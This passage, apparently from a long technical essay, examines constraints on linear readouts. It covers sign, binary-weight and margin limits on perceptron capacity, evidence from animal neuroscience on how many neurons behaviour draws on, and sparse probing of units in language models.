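Statistical physicists use storage capacity to measure how much such limits restrict a probe. They take P patterns of N random activations and give each a random label. The capacity is the largest P/N at which some probe can still get every label right. Without such limits, it is 2 for large N, which agrees with Cover's count of labellings. *On the Classification Capability of Sign-Constrained Perceptrons* (Legenstein and Maass, 2008) describes how Elizabeth Gardner derived this result in the 1980s. (A perceptron is a linear classifier with a threshold.) She calculated what fraction of all possible weight vectors gives the right labels, and found that it vanishes when P/N exceeds 2.

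Gardner's method also covers margins. If the activations are independent with variance 1, and every pattern must lie at least κ from the decision boundary, the capacity is

α_c(κ) = 1 / [(1 + κ²)Φ(κ) + κφ(κ)]

where φ is the normal density. At κ = 0 this gives 2, and it falls quickly as the margin grows.

The constraint of fixed signs comes from Dale's law, a regularity in the brain in which a neuron either excites the cells it connects to or inhibits them. A cell that reads from other neurons can adjust how strongly each one affects it, but usually can't turn excitation into inhibition. Legenstein and Maass report that Amit and colleagues showed in 1989 that fixing the signs halves the capacity, from 2 to 1.

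Discrete weights are a more severe limit, since each weight can take only a few values. If each weight must be +1 or −1 and there is no constant term, there are 2ᴺ possible probes. Each labels a random pattern correctly half the time, so each new pattern eliminates about half of the remaining probes. After more than N patterns, the expected number left is below one, so the capacity can't exceed 1. Krauth and Mézard (1989), in *Storage capacity of memory networks with binary couplings*, calculated that it is about 0.83, but did not prove this rigorously. *A note on the capacity of the binary perceptron* (2024) gives a complete proof that the capacity is below 0.847, and cites a lower bound by Ding and Sun that matches the prediction of 0.833.

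| Limit on the probe | Patterns per input | Patterns for 16,384 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 32,768 |
| Fixed signs | 1 | 16,384 |
| Every weight +1 or −1 | 0.83 | about 13,600 |
| Margin κ = 1, any signs | 0.52 | about 8,500 |
| Margin κ = 2, any signs | 0.20 | about 3,300 |

Fixed signs and binary weights do little to prevent memorisation. If the neurons in a full layer of Pythia-6.9B behaved like random inputs, a sign-constrained probe on that layer could still fit random labels on all 5,397 source files in the programming-language dataset of Gurnee and colleagues, but a probe with a margin of 2 could not. Restricting a probe to ten neurons prevents memorisation far more than any of these limits, since such a probe cannot fit even 180 random labels. The case for limiting the signs or strengths of weights therefore has to be that it makes the probe more like a particular reader.

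The halving of capacity is also an average over random patterns, and the loss on a given set of patterns can be far larger or smaller. Legenstein and Maass prove that fixing the signs of the weights lowers the VC dimension of a perceptron with n inputs only from n + 1 to n. But they construct sets of m linearly independent patterns for which a sign-constrained perceptron can produce at most m + 1 of the 2ᵐ labellings, while an unconstrained one can produce them all. For positive weights, the construction orders the patterns so that each is at least as large as the previous one in every input. If one pattern pushes the sum above the threshold, every later pattern does too.

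Requiring positive weights does not limit what a probe can do if every pattern has the same total activity T. Adding a constant b to every weight then adds bT to every sum, and the probe can cancel this by subtracting bT from c. A large enough b therefore makes every weight positive without changing any answers. Legenstein and Maass prove a general version of this condition. In simulations, they also found that sign-constrained perceptrons could classify more when the input patterns were sparse, with few neurons active at a time.

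In the earlier example of neurons A = y + z and B = z + e, the probe A − B reached a d-prime of 20 by using B to cancel the noise z. A readout that can't use negative weights can't do this. B would only add noise, so its best weight is zero, and d-prime falls back to 2. If A were excitatory and B inhibitory, the readout could subtract B again.

Binary weights cause a different problem, because a probe that must give every neuron a weight of +1 or −1 cannot leave any of them out. Suppose one neuron has a d-prime of 2 and 399 others carry only independent noise of the same size. The signal stays the same, but the noise grows by a factor of √400, so d-prime drops to 0.1. Binary weights reduce d-prime much less when the signal is spread widely. If the neurons' individual d-primes follow a normal distribution around zero and their noise is independent, keeping only the signs of the best weights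 preserves √(2/π), or about 80 per cent, of the best d-prime.

### Why positive weights with a margin fall to zero

In *Optimal Information Storage and the Distribution of Synaptic Weights*, Brunel, Hakim and colleagues (2004) derived the distribution of weights in a perceptron that has positive weights and stores as much as it can. They used the perceptron to model a Purkinje cell, a large neuron in the cerebellum with about 150,000 excitatory inputs from small cells called granule cells. Each pattern makes a random fraction f of the inputs active. For the cell to store a pattern reliably, the sum of the active weights must be at least κ above the threshold θ if the cell should fire, and at least κ below it if it should not.

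At maximum capacity with κ = 0, half of the weights are exactly zero, and the rest follow one half of a bell curve. Brunel and colleagues show that the share of zeros rises towards 100 per cent as κ increases. In their simulations of learning, many patterns at first made the cell fire when it should have stayed silent. Each such error reduced the weights of all the active inputs, and repeated reductions brought many weights to zero, where the sign constraint stopped them from going negative.

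A rough calculation shows why a larger margin means more zeros. The sum must be close to θ on average, so f Σⱼwⱼ ≈ θ, which fixes the total weight. The sum's standard deviation across patterns is √(f(1 − f) Σⱼwⱼ²), which must be large enough to put patterns at least κ above or below the threshold. A larger κ therefore requires a larger Σⱼwⱼ² with the same Σⱼwⱼ. If weights could be negative, the cell could achieve this by making some weights more positive and others more negative, but with only positive weights it has to concentrate the same total on fewer inputs.

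The theory fits what is known of real Purkinje cells. Anatomy suggests that more than half of the granule cells tested should connect to a given Purkinje cell, but electrical recordings had detected connections from only about 10 per cent. This implies that roughly 80 per cent of the connections are silent. Brunel and colleagues fitted their distribution to 104 detected connections and this estimate of the silent share. The fit implied a substantial margin and a capacity of about 0.26 patterns per input, or 40,000 patterns. But the silent share is an indirect estimate, and a connection could go undetected because it was weak. If only half the connections were undetectable, the best fit would put the cell at 66 per cent of its capacity instead of 97. This matters because the theory predicts weights of exactly zero for a readout at capacity, and with fewer patterns to store, the same weights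 can be small but nonzero.

Random patterns are unlike the inputs of any real network, but Clopath, Nadal and Brunel (2012), in *Storage of Correlated Patterns in Standard and Bistable Purkinje Cell Models*, found that correlations between patterns raise the capacity without changing the distribution of weights at capacity. Requiring positive weights and a margin can therefore make a probe sparse even without a limit on the number of nonzero weights, though much less sparse than a k-sparse probe. A probe on 16,384 neurons with 80 per cent of its weights at zero would still read about 3,300 neurons.

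### Balancing excitation and inhibition

A Purkinje cell that receives only excitation can't use large weights, because its summed input would always exceed the threshold. Rubin and colleagues studied what a neuron can do when some inputs are inhibitory. Their model neuron has non-negative inputs, weights of fixed sign, a threshold of 1 in suitable units, and a cap Γ on the L2 norm of the weights.

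They found two kinds of solution. Take a neuron with 10,000 inputs, each with an activity of around 1. In an unbalanced solution the weights are around 1/10,000, so the total excitation is about the size of the threshold and the L2 norm is about 0.01. In a balanced solution the weights are around 1/100 and the norm is about 1. Excitation alone would then be many times the threshold, but inhibition cancels nearly all of it. The weighted sums for two patterns differ by roughly the norm, which is about 0.01 in the unbalanced solution and 1 in the balanced one. Output noise of 0.1 would therefore hide the difference in the unbalanced solution but hardly affect the balanced one. The effect of input noise scales with the weights, and both solutions can tolerate it.

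Balanced solutions cost some capacity if there are too many excitatory inputs. The best excitatory fraction is

f* = CV_exc / (CV_exc + CV_inh)

where CV is the standard deviation of an input's activity across patterns divided by its mean. At or below f*, balanced solutions exist all the way up to full capacity. Above f*, they run out earlier, and with no inhibition there are none. About 80 per cent of cortical inputs are excitatory, which would be optimal if CV_exc were four times CV_inh, but Rubin and colleagues say that existing data make these quantities hard to estimate.

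Rubin and colleagues also show that a large margin does not protect against output noise. The margin used in machine learning, the distance m/‖w‖₂, measures tolerance of input noise, and the weights that maximised it were unbalanced over a wide range of settings. In a simulated memory network of 2,000 neurons, memories stored with balanced weights withstood about ten times as much output noise as those stored with maximum-margin weights, but slightly less input noise. When Rubin and colleagues trained a perceptron with the same input noise but different levels of output noise, the weights became balanced only with the stronger output noise.

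A standard support vector machine maximises the same margin, so a probe trained that way could tolerate noise in the activations but be sensitive to noise in the stage that reads them. Whether this matters depends on the system. In a language model, the closest counterpart to input noise is interference from overlapping features. To build a realistic probe for an animal's brain, an experimenter has to decide how much of the noise enters before the probe's weighted sum and how much after it.

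### One strong neuron or four hundred weak ones

Limits on neurons and limits on weights can favour opposite readouts. Suppose an area contains one neuron with a d-prime of 2 and a pool of 400 neurons with a d-prime of 0.2 each, all with noise of standard deviation 1. A threshold on the strong neuron is right about 84 per cent of the time, and a threshold on one weak neuron is right about 54 per cent of the time.

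For a pool of n similar neurons with equal weights, the difference between the class means grows by a factor of n. If every pair has noise correlation ρ, the variance of the summed noise is n + n(n − 1)ρ, so

d′_pool = d′√(n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

With independent noise, the pool of 400 neurons has a d′_pool of 0.2 × 20 = 4.0 and is right about 98 per cent of the time. With a pairwise correlation of 0.1, d′_pool is only about 0.63, and the pool is right 62 per cent of the time. Adding neurons would hardly help, because d′_pool can never exceed d′/√ρ, which is also about 0.63. The pool does worse than the strong neuron once the correlation exceeds 0.0075.

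Now suppose that no weight may exceed 1 and that output noise with standard deviation 10 is added after the sum. The strong neuron's signal is 2 and the total noise has standard deviation √101, so its d-prime is 0.20. The pool's signal is 80, so the same output noise barely lowers its d-prime.

| Readout | d-prime without output noise | d-prime with output noise of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| One strong neuron | 2.0 | 0.20 |
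| 400 weak neurons, independent noise | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| 400 weak neurons, correlation 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.62 |

A reader without output noise does better with the strong neuron than with the correlated pool, but output noise and a cap on each weight make the pool the better choice, even though its neurons are individually weak and share their noise. A 1-sparse probe would select the strong neuron in both cases. If later neurons in this area have tightly capped weights and a lot of internal noise, the 1-sparse probe is a poor model of what they can read.

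Capping the total Σⱼ|wⱼ|, rather than each weight, favours the strong neuron. If the total can't exceed 1, each neuron in the pool gets a weight of 1/400, and the pool's d-prime under the same output noise is 0.02, against 0.20 for the strong neuron. So a bound on individual synapses encourages wide pooling, while a bound on a cell's total synaptic weight can encourage sparse readout.

The signs of the weights also matter when noise is correlated. Suppose half of the 400 weak neurons fire more when the property is present and the other half fire less, with the same noise correlation of 0.1 between all pairs. A readout that subtracts the second half from the first cancels the shared noise and reaches a d-prime of about 4.2. A readout limited to positive weights has to ignore the second half and reaches only 0.62. This drop is far larger than the halving of storage capacity, which applies to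 random patterns that have no shared noise to cancel.

### Sparse positive maps from networks to brains

Researchers who compare artificial networks with brains have used these limits. The usual method fits a linear map that predicts the response of each voxel or neuron from a network's units. Such a map can reproduce almost any response by adding the responses of some units and subtracting those of others. In 2024, Jacob Prince and colleagues proposed a stricter test for regions of human visual cortex that respond selectively to faces, bodies, scenes or words. They predicted each region's responses from network units with matching selectivity, using only a few nonzero weights, all positive. Under these limits, a good prediction requires units whose responses already resemble those of the region.

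In *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025), Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, including Prince, ask how strict such a map should be. They propose using the strictest class of maps that can still predict one individual's responses from another's as accurately as possible. Two people's visual areas do the same job with different cells, so a map can be too strict to match even the same area across two people. A network's failure under such a map is no evidence that the network differs from a brain.

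Thobani and colleagues tested several classes of map on scans of seven visual areas in people who had viewed 1,000 natural images. They measured how accurately each class predicted the same area in another person, and how well it distinguished different areas (its specificity). Ridge regression, which limits neither the signs nor the number of weights, did best on both measures. Sparse regression did worse on both, whether or not its weights had to be positive. Soft matching, which pairs units almost one to one, had the lowest specificity. Stricter maps do make different areas look different, but they also make the same area look different in two people. A good comparison has to separate different areas while still matching the same area across people.

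The map could also be too flexible. One test used a simulated population of image networks that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. A seven-layer network used as the map predicted responses about as well as a much simpler map that accounted for the activation function, but it was worse at telling layers apart. In recordings from individual neurons in 31 mice, a map of the simpler kind predicted responses better than ridge regression, and soft matching again did worst.

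The human result is limited evidence about sparse readout by cells. A sparse combination of voxels may be a dense combination of cells, and a voxel's response doesn't have the fixed sign that Dale's law gives a cell's output. Extracting a property for the next stage to use is also a different task from predicting one brain from another, and may need far less information.

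## Which readout models predict what animals do

Researchers can also judge a readout model by behaviour. If an animal acts on a particular weighted sum of its neurons, a decoder that reads that sum should succeed and fail where the animal does. The sum should also vary with the animal's choices when the stimulus stays the same. A model can fail this test by outperforming the animal, because it then relies on information that the animal does not fully use.

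### Sparse activity and sparse readout

Activity is sparse when only a few neurons fire at any moment. Most of the activations in a probe's weighted sum are then near zero, though the set near zero may change from one occasion to the next. Readout is sparse when a later neuron draws on only a few inputs, which for a probe means that most of the weights are zero on every occasion. A neuron with inputs from 10,000 others, of which 50 are firing, combines sparse activity with dense readout.

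Ivanova and colleagues wrote that biological readout is probably sparse, citing four works that are mainly about neural activity rather than readout. In 1969, Horace Barlow wrote about how sensory systems might represent the world with few impulses. William Vinje and Jack Gallant reported in 2000 that V1 neurons in monkeys respond more sparsely when a natural scene extends beyond the small patch that drives them. Bruno Olshausen and David Field reviewed such findings in 2004 and argued that sparse activity makes later processing easier. In 2013, Omri Barak, Mattia Rigotti and Stefano Fusi modelled how the fraction of active neurons affects what a later stage can learn, using an ordinary linear readout that can put a weight on every neuron.

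Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes in the V1 superficial layer*, found that only about 0.5 per cent of the V1 neurons they imaged in awake monkeys responded strongly to any one natural image. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, which draws on recordings from 453 neurons in V1 and 394 in the later area V4, describes a continuum from sparse to non-sparse responses. Sparse activity can even favour a broad readout. *Invariant visual object recognition* reports that neurons in the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late stage of the visual pathway for objects, fire strongly to few stimuli and carry independent information up to at least tens of neurons, so a readout limited to three or four of them would lose information.

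The study that comes closest to supporting sparse readout is *Natural images are reliably represented by sparse and variable populations of neurons* (Yoshida and Ohki, 2020). Yoshida and Ohki recorded several hundred V1 neurons in anaesthetised and awake mice, and used linear decoding to reconstruct the natural images the mice had seen. A small number of highly responsive neurons was enough to reconstruct a single image, and adding the remaining neurons made the reconstruction worse. Ivanova and colleagues cite this result when they suggest limiting the number of neurons a probe may use.

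But different images excite different neurons, so a readout with fixed weights on ten of them could reconstruct very few images. To do what the decoder did, a later stage would need connections to nearly all the recorded neurons and some way to ignore weak responses, such as a threshold on each input. Such a readout would be nonlinear and have many inputs, unlike a k-sparse probe. The experiment also did not test behaviour, since the mice did not report what they saw, and a mouse's brain may not reconstruct the image at all.

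Valentino Braitenberg and Almut Schüz estimated that a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex contains about 700 million synapses and 90,000 neurons, or roughly 8,000 synapses per neuron. One neuron may make several synapses on the same cell, so each cell has fewer distinct inputs than synapses, though probably still more than a thousand. In macaques, Guy Elston counted spines on the lower dendrites of pyramidal cells and found fewer than a thousand per cell in V1 and several thousand in IT. Each spine usually marks one excitatory synapse. Truly sparse readers exist outside the cortex. A granule cell in the cerebellum typically has about four excitatory inputs, far fewer than the Purkinje cells that receive its output have.

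These counts treat strong and weak synapses alike. In 2015, Lee Cossell and colleagues measured connections between neurons in the upper layers of mouse V1 and found that each neuron gets most of its local excitation from a few strong inputs, which come from neurons with similar responses. Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, found that neurons with similar responses also connect preferentially across layers and visual areas. Cortical readout therefore seems to use many connections but put most of the weight on a few. A probe that reads only ten neurons would be too sparse to model this, and one with equal weights would spread its weight too evenly.

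### One neuron, a pool or a weighted sum

Researchers have debated three hypotheses about readout since the 1960s. Under the lower-envelope principle, behaviour follows the most sensitive neuron, or the few most sensitive, and ignores the rest. The name comes from a plot of every neuron's threshold against the stimulus, where the animal's threshold should run along the lower edge of the curves. Under pooling, a later stage adds up the responses of many neurons with equal weights. Under the third hypothesis, the weights are the ones that best separate the stimuli, given how the neurons' noise is correlated.

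In 1992, Kenneth Britten and colleagues tested how well single neurons could explain judgements of motion. Monkeys watched a field of dots, some moving together and the rest at random, and reported the direction of the dots that moved together. Britten and colleagues recorded one neuron at a time in the motion area MT and matched the dots to its preferred direction and speed. They then calculated how often an ideal observer could judge the direction correctly by comparing the neuron's response with that of an imaginary neuron that preferred the opposite direction. The average neuron was about as sensitive as the monkey, and some were more sensitive.

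Neither simple hypothesis easily explained this. If a typical neuron performs as well as the monkey, averaging hundreds of independent neurons should do far better, and so should using only the best one. In 1996, Michael Shadlen and colleagues simulated decisions with pools of neurons drawn from the same data. They best reproduced the monkeys' behaviour with pools of at least 100 neurons whose noise was weakly correlated, which stops averaging from removing the noise. The pools also had to include neurons poorly tuned to the motion being judged, and the model needed extra noise after pooling.

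Their model also explained why the firing of so many neurons varies with the monkey's choice. When the dots were equally ambiguous on every trial, an MT neuron tended to fire slightly more when the monkey chose that neuron's preferred direction. If the monkey's choices depended on only a few independent neurons, only those few would predict them, and they would do so well. The weak relation found across many neurons is consistent with the monkey using a large pool of neurons that share noise.

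Near-threshold tasks like this one may make single neurons look unusually good. Azeredo da Silveira and Berry (2014) point out in *High-Fidelity Coding with Correlated Neurons* that most everyday visual judgements are almost free of error, and that a single noisy neuron cannot be that accurate. They simulated two pools of neurons, each responding more strongly to one of two stimuli. With about 90 neurons and pairwise correlations of only 0.01 to 0.03, noise shared between the pools reduced the error rate by many orders of magnitude compared with independent noise, because shared noise cancels in the difference between the pools. Correlations within a pool raised the error rate.

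Adibi, McDonald and colleagues (2014), in *Population Decoding in Rat Barrel Cortex*, compared all three kinds of readout on recorded neurons. The barrel cortex processes touch from the whiskers. In six anaesthetised rats, they vibrated the whiskers at twelve amplitudes, 100 times each, and counted spikes in the next 50 milliseconds. For a pair of amplitudes with mean responses μ₁ and μ₂ and noise covariances Σ₁ and Σ₂, the best weights are proportional to

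(Σ₁ + Σ₂)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂)

Some of these weights may be negative, so that shared noise cancels.

Pooling did better than the best single neuron in some groups and worse in others. For groups of eight neurons, the optimal weights raised discriminability by 96.8 per cent over pooling. These weights were different for each of the 66 pairs of amplitudes, so an animal would have to know in advance which two amplitudes it was comparing to use them. With one set of weights for all pairs, the average gain across group sizes was 54.8 per cent. The single set kept about 96 per cent of its discriminability on trials not used to fit the weights, so little of the gain came from overfitting.

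Removing one neuron reduced discriminability by 31 per cent in a group of two but by only 5 per cent in a group of seven. This suggests that several neurons carried overlapping information and a later stage could do without any one of them. But the rats were unconscious, so the comparison can show which readout would work best but not which one rats use.

### Predicting human errors in object recognition

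Object recognition allows a harder test of readout models, because people find some objects easy to tell apart and others very difficult. For *Simple Learned Weighted Sums of Inferior Temporal Neuronal Firing Rates*, Majaj, Hong and colleagues (2015) made 5,760 images from 64 three-dimensional models of animals, boats, cars, chairs, faces, fruits, planes and tables. Each image showed one object on a random natural background. In the harder images, the object's position, size and orientation also varied.

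104 people saw images for 100 milliseconds each and picked one of eight answers. Some named the category, others said which of eight cars they had seen, and others which of eight faces. Majaj and colleagues computed a d-prime for each object at each level of variation. They left out eight face tests on which people performed at chance, leaving 64 tests. The average d-prime was 3.46 for categories, 1.49 for cars and 0.50 for faces.

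Two monkeys looked at images from the same set while electrodes recorded from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4. Most sites picked up several neurons. The monkeys only had to keep their eyes on a dot, so the comparison assumes that monkeys and people recognise objects in similar ways.

Majaj and colleagues trained decoders on responses to some images, tested them on others, and compared the decoders' d-primes with human ones using two measures. Consistency was the rank correlation between them across the 64 tests, and performance was the median ratio of predicted to human d-prime. The median consistency between one person's d-primes and the whole group's was 0.93, so a successful readout had to come close to that.

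The researchers tested 944 kinds of readout, which differed in brain area, time window, decoder and training. No decoder based on pixels, simulated V1 neurons, the computer-vision methods of the time or V4 activity reached human consistency. A weighted sum of IT firing rates between 70 and 170 milliseconds after the image appeared reached it with about 100 sites.

The V4 decoders beat people on some tests in which the object always appeared in the same view, but did much worse than people when the view varied. Adding sites could not fix both errors. By extrapolation, about 22,000 V4 sites would match the median human d-prime, but the pattern of performance across tests would still not match people's. In further tests where objects always appeared at the centre of the image, consistency with people was 0.87 for IT, close to the 0.89 between people, and −0.20 for V4. A linear decoder can thus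 read object information from V4 that people do not seem to act on directly, at least not through a linear readout of that kind.

About 100 sites were enough to reproduce the pattern of errors, but matching human accuracy took many more neurons. Majaj and colleagues averaged each site's response over about 50 presentations, while a person has to decide after one. They estimated that 529 averaged sites would reach human performance, that each site was equivalent to about two single neurons, and that about 60 times as many neurons were needed without averaging. Multiplying these gives roughly 60,000 neurons. This figure depends on how noise is shared among neurons nobody has recorded together, and on how much training the decoder gets. With 60,000 neurons, the decoder needed about 40 training images per object.

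Sixty thousand neurons is under one per cent of the about 10 million that project out of IT, but it's several times the number of synapses on a typical cortical neuron, so a single later neuron probably could not compute the whole sum. Several neurons could each compute part of it and pass their results on. Together they would behave like one linear decoder, though each would receive far fewer inputs.

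Jia, Hong and DiCarlo (2021), in *Unsupervised changes in core object recognition behavior are predicted by neural plasticity*, combined the same kind of readout with a model of how IT neurons change with visual experience, and largely predicted how people's recognition changed. There is also causal evidence that recognition depends on IT. In 2019, Rishi Rajalingham and James DiCarlo temporarily silenced small patches of IT in monkeys and found that silencing different patches impaired different discriminations. This supports reading from IT, but it doesn't determine the readout's weights.

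### Inferring weights from choices

The relation between single neurons and choices might seem to reveal the weights themselves. Suppose that an animal estimates a stimulus as ŝ = w·a, where a is the vector of firing rates. The choice correlation of neuron k is the correlation between its firing rate and ŝ over repeated presentations of the same stimulus. Lakshminarasimhan, Pouget and colleagues (2018), in *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations*, write it as

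C_k = (Σw)_k / (σ_k √(w·Σw))

where Σ is the noise covariance and σ_k is the standard deviation of neuron k's noise. The weights appear only after multiplication by Σ, so a neuron's choice correlation depends on every neuron that shares its noise. A neuron with zero weight has a choice correlation of 0.5 if the animal reads only one other neuron and the two have a noise correlation of 0.5.

The formula becomes much simpler if the weights are optimal. Let f′_k be the change in neuron k's mean response per unit change in the stimulus. The best weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹f′, so Σw is proportional to f′ and the covariance cancels. This leaves

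C_k = ϑ / ϑ_k

where ϑ is the animal's discrimination threshold and ϑ_k = σ_k/f′_k is the threshold of a decoder that reads only neuron k. If a neuron's threshold is five times the animal's, its choice correlation should be 0.2. Experimenters can check this one neuron at a time, without measuring the noise that neurons share.

Passing the check doesn't reveal which neurons the animal reads, because of a kind of noise known as information-limiting correlations. Cortical neurons get their signals from a smaller number of sensory neurons, and inherit any errors in them. If those sensory neurons signal a direction that is slightly too far left, the whole cortical population responds as if the stimulus really were further left. Averaging over more cortical neurons cannot remove the error. Mathematically, this adds a term in the direction of f′ to the covariance:

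Σ = Σ₀ + ε f′f′ᵀ

An unbiased estimate requires w·f′ = 1, since a change in the stimulus must change the estimate by the same amount. Its variance is therefore

w·Σw = w·Σ₀w + ε

The weights affect only the first term, so any weighting that averages out most of Σ₀ has a variance close to ε, even if its weights are very different from the best ones.

For example, take 10,000 equally sensitive neurons with f′_k = 1, private noise with a variance of 10, and information-limiting noise with ε = 1. Any two neurons have a noise correlation of about 0.09. Suppose the animal gives equal weight to every neuron it reads.

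| Neurons read | Threshold | Choice correlation, neurons read | Choice correlation, neurons not read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.32 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 1.05 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.30 | none left |

The animal's behaviour easily rules out a single-neuron readout, but readouts of 100 and 10,000 neurons have thresholds within 5 per cent of each other. Their choice correlations are 0.32 and 0.29, and telling these apart for one neuron would take thousands of trials. Limiting the readout to 100 neurons therefore has little effect on this animal's performance and is hard to detect from its behaviour.

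### Two opposite weightings of MSTd and VIP

Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues applied these ideas to monkeys judging which way they were heading. Experiments on two brain areas had given conflicting results. Neurons in the ventral intraparietal area (VIP) predicted the monkeys' choices much better than neurons in the dorsal medial superior temporal area (MSTd), but inactivating MSTd impaired the monkeys' judgements, while inactivating VIP did not.

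They combined the two kinds of evidence by treating each area as producing its own estimate of heading, with the monkey acting on a weighted average. Their method infers each area's weight without needing the weights of individual neurons, but it does need an assumption about noise. In one model, neurons with similar tuning share more noise, and the total information grows with the number of neurons. An optimal readout of a large area would then have a tiny threshold, and choice correlations would be too small to measure. Since the choice correlations found in experiments are measurable, this model implies that the brain reads mainly the noisiest patterns of activity and discards most of the information. The other model has information-limiting noise, so choice correlations can be large without the brain discarding most of the information.

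Depending on the noise, the data were consistent with VIP having either more weight than it should or less. Silencing an area can be harmless even when it has too much weight, as a simple example shows. Suppose the MSTd estimate has a variance of 1, the VIP estimate has a variance of 2, and their errors are independent. The best weight for VIP is 1/3, which gives a combined variance of 0.67. With a weight of 0, the variance is 1. With a weight of 2/3, it is (1/3)² × 1 + (2/3)² × 2, which is also 1. If VIP is silenced and the monkey relies on MSTd alone, the variance is 1, so the monkey does no worse than before, whether it had ignored VIP or overused it.

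In this simple case, choice correlations would distinguish the two weightings, because an ignored area with independent noise has no choice correlations. In a real brain, noise in VIP may be correlated with noise in MSTd, so VIP activity could correlate with the monkey's choices without influencing them. Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues propose measuring choice correlations during inactivation, when the two weightings predict different results. They also warn that the brain may reweight its remaining areas after an inactivation, so a small change in behaviour doesn't prove that the silenced area had little influence beforehand.

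### When the mean response carries no signal

All these readouts add up firing rates, which may be the wrong operation. Yang, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Revealing nonlinear neural decoding by analyzing choices*, give the example of a model neuron that detects edges at a particular angle. A dark-to-light edge raises its response and a light-to-dark edge at the same angle lowers it. If both are equally common, the average response is the same at every angle, so no weighted sum of such neurons can recover the angle reliably. But the response is furthest from its average, in either direction, when the edge is at the preferred angle, so squaring the response recovers the angle.

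Yang and colleagues extend the test for optimal decoding to squares, products and other nonlinear functions of the responses. For any such quantity R, the prediction is that

C_R = d′_R / d′

where d′_R is the d-prime available from R alone and d′ is the animal's own. They applied the test to V1 recordings from monkeys that had to judge which of two distributions an oriented pattern came from. The results were consistent with nearly optimal nonlinear decoding.

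In this task, a purely linear probe on V1 could miss signals that influence the monkey, however many neurons it used. This is consistent with the success of the linear readout from IT, because several nonlinear stages lie between V1 and IT. Information-limiting noise makes it harder to identify the exact computation from this test, since a range of nonlinear readouts could perform almost optimally.

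### How few neurons can drive a report

Stimulation avoids the ambiguity of correlations because the experimenter causes the activity. In 1990, Daniel Salzman, Britten and Newsome passed weak currents into small groups of MT neurons while monkeys judged the direction of moving dots. This biased the monkeys' judgments towards the direction those neurons responded to most strongly. However, the current excited an unknown number of cells, so the researchers couldn't determine how few would have been enough to bias the judgments.

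Later experiments controlled the number of activated neurons more closely. Daniel Huber and colleagues (2008) made some barrel cortex neurons in mice sensitive to light, and trained the mice to report when light activated those neurons. The mice could detect a single spike in each of about 300 neurons, or five spikes in each of about 60. Arthur Houweling and Michael Brecht, also in 2008, stimulated single barrel cortex neurons in rats. The rats responded in an extra 5 per cent of trials on average, with large differences between cells. Henry Dalgleish and colleagues (2020) activated chosen sets of neurons in mice with focused light. The mice began to detect the activity at about 14 neurons, and detection improved steeply before levelling off at about 37.

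These results rule out a readout that needs thousands of neurons to change before behaviour changes. They are weaker evidence that the readout has few inputs. A later neuron that counts spikes from 8,000 inputs could detect 14 extra ones if they arrived together and the background was quiet. The stimulated neurons also affect their neighbours, and Dalgleish and colleagues found that activating a group suppressed others nearby. The animals had also practised detecting artificial activity, sometimes for many sessions, and may have learned to give unusual weight to the neurons that earned them a reward.

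### Did any limit improve the prediction?

Majaj and colleagues compared their weighted sum with several restricted readouts on the same 64 tests, including some that used fewer IT sites. Consistency with people's behaviour rose as they added sites and levelled off at around 100. But they mostly drew the sites at random, whereas a k-sparse probe picks the best ones for its task. Sixteen well-chosen sites might predict behaviour better than sixteen random ones, so this result is only indirect evidence against a sparse reader.

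Restricting how the weights could be set made little difference. Besides support vector machines, Majaj and colleagues used a simpler decoder that compared each response with the average response to the target object, without any optimisation. Both could match the human pattern. Much cruder weights might therefore be enough for a readout in the brain, but behaviour on these tests does not favour them over optimised ones.

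Limiting the readout to particular neurons did not help either. IT contains patches of cells that respond mostly to faces, and one theory is that only these cells support judgements about faces. In the decoders that distinguished faces from other objects, 87.5 per cent of the most heavily weighted sites were probably in face patches. In those that told one face from another, the figure was only 12.5 per cent. When Majaj and colleagues restricted the face decoders to the likely face-patch sites, the decoders matched people no better, and perhaps slightly worse.

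Noise had a clearer effect. Decoding from single presentations barely changed the relation between consistency and performance, but it greatly raised the number of neurons needed. In the motion task, noise lowered the accuracy of the simulated decisions to the monkeys' level. Noise helps predict how accurate an animal is, although Shadlen and colleagues chose the amount of noise partly to fit the behaviour.

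None of these studies shows that a linear decoder with limits on the number, size or signs of its weights predicts behaviour better than an unrestricted one. For object recognition, the largest improvement came from choosing the right brain area, since the same type of decoder failed on V4 and succeeded on IT.

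## What k-sparse probes find in language models

Language models allow a cleaner test of few-neuron readouts than animals do, because researchers can record every neuron on as much labelled text as they like. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, trained linear probes on the internal states of recurrent networks, ranked the units by weight, and retrained the probes on the top 10 per cent. In an English translation model, accuracy on parts of speech fell from 93.5 to 89.1 per cent, which is lower than the 91.6 per cent scored by guessing each word's most common tag. The bottom 10 per cent of units gave 80.6 per cent. A couple of units held a quarter of the probe's weight for months of the year, while the same share for nouns, verbs and adjectives was spread over several dozen.

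In 2020, Nadir Durrani and colleagues looked for sparsely represented features in pre-trained language models. In *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020) asked how many of BERT's 768 units are needed to capture a grammatical property. A greedy search for 50 units would have meant training about 38,400 probes, one for each candidate at each step. They instead fitted one Gaussian per class to all the units, which gave them a probe for any subset once they deleted the other units from the mean and covariance. Across 36 languages, 35 units on average captured a reasonable amount of the information, and two units largely separated past from present tense in English. These probes can draw curved boundaries, so they are less restricted than k-sparse linear probes. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021) surveyed work of this kind in *Neuron-level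 Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*.

### A hundred features in seven models

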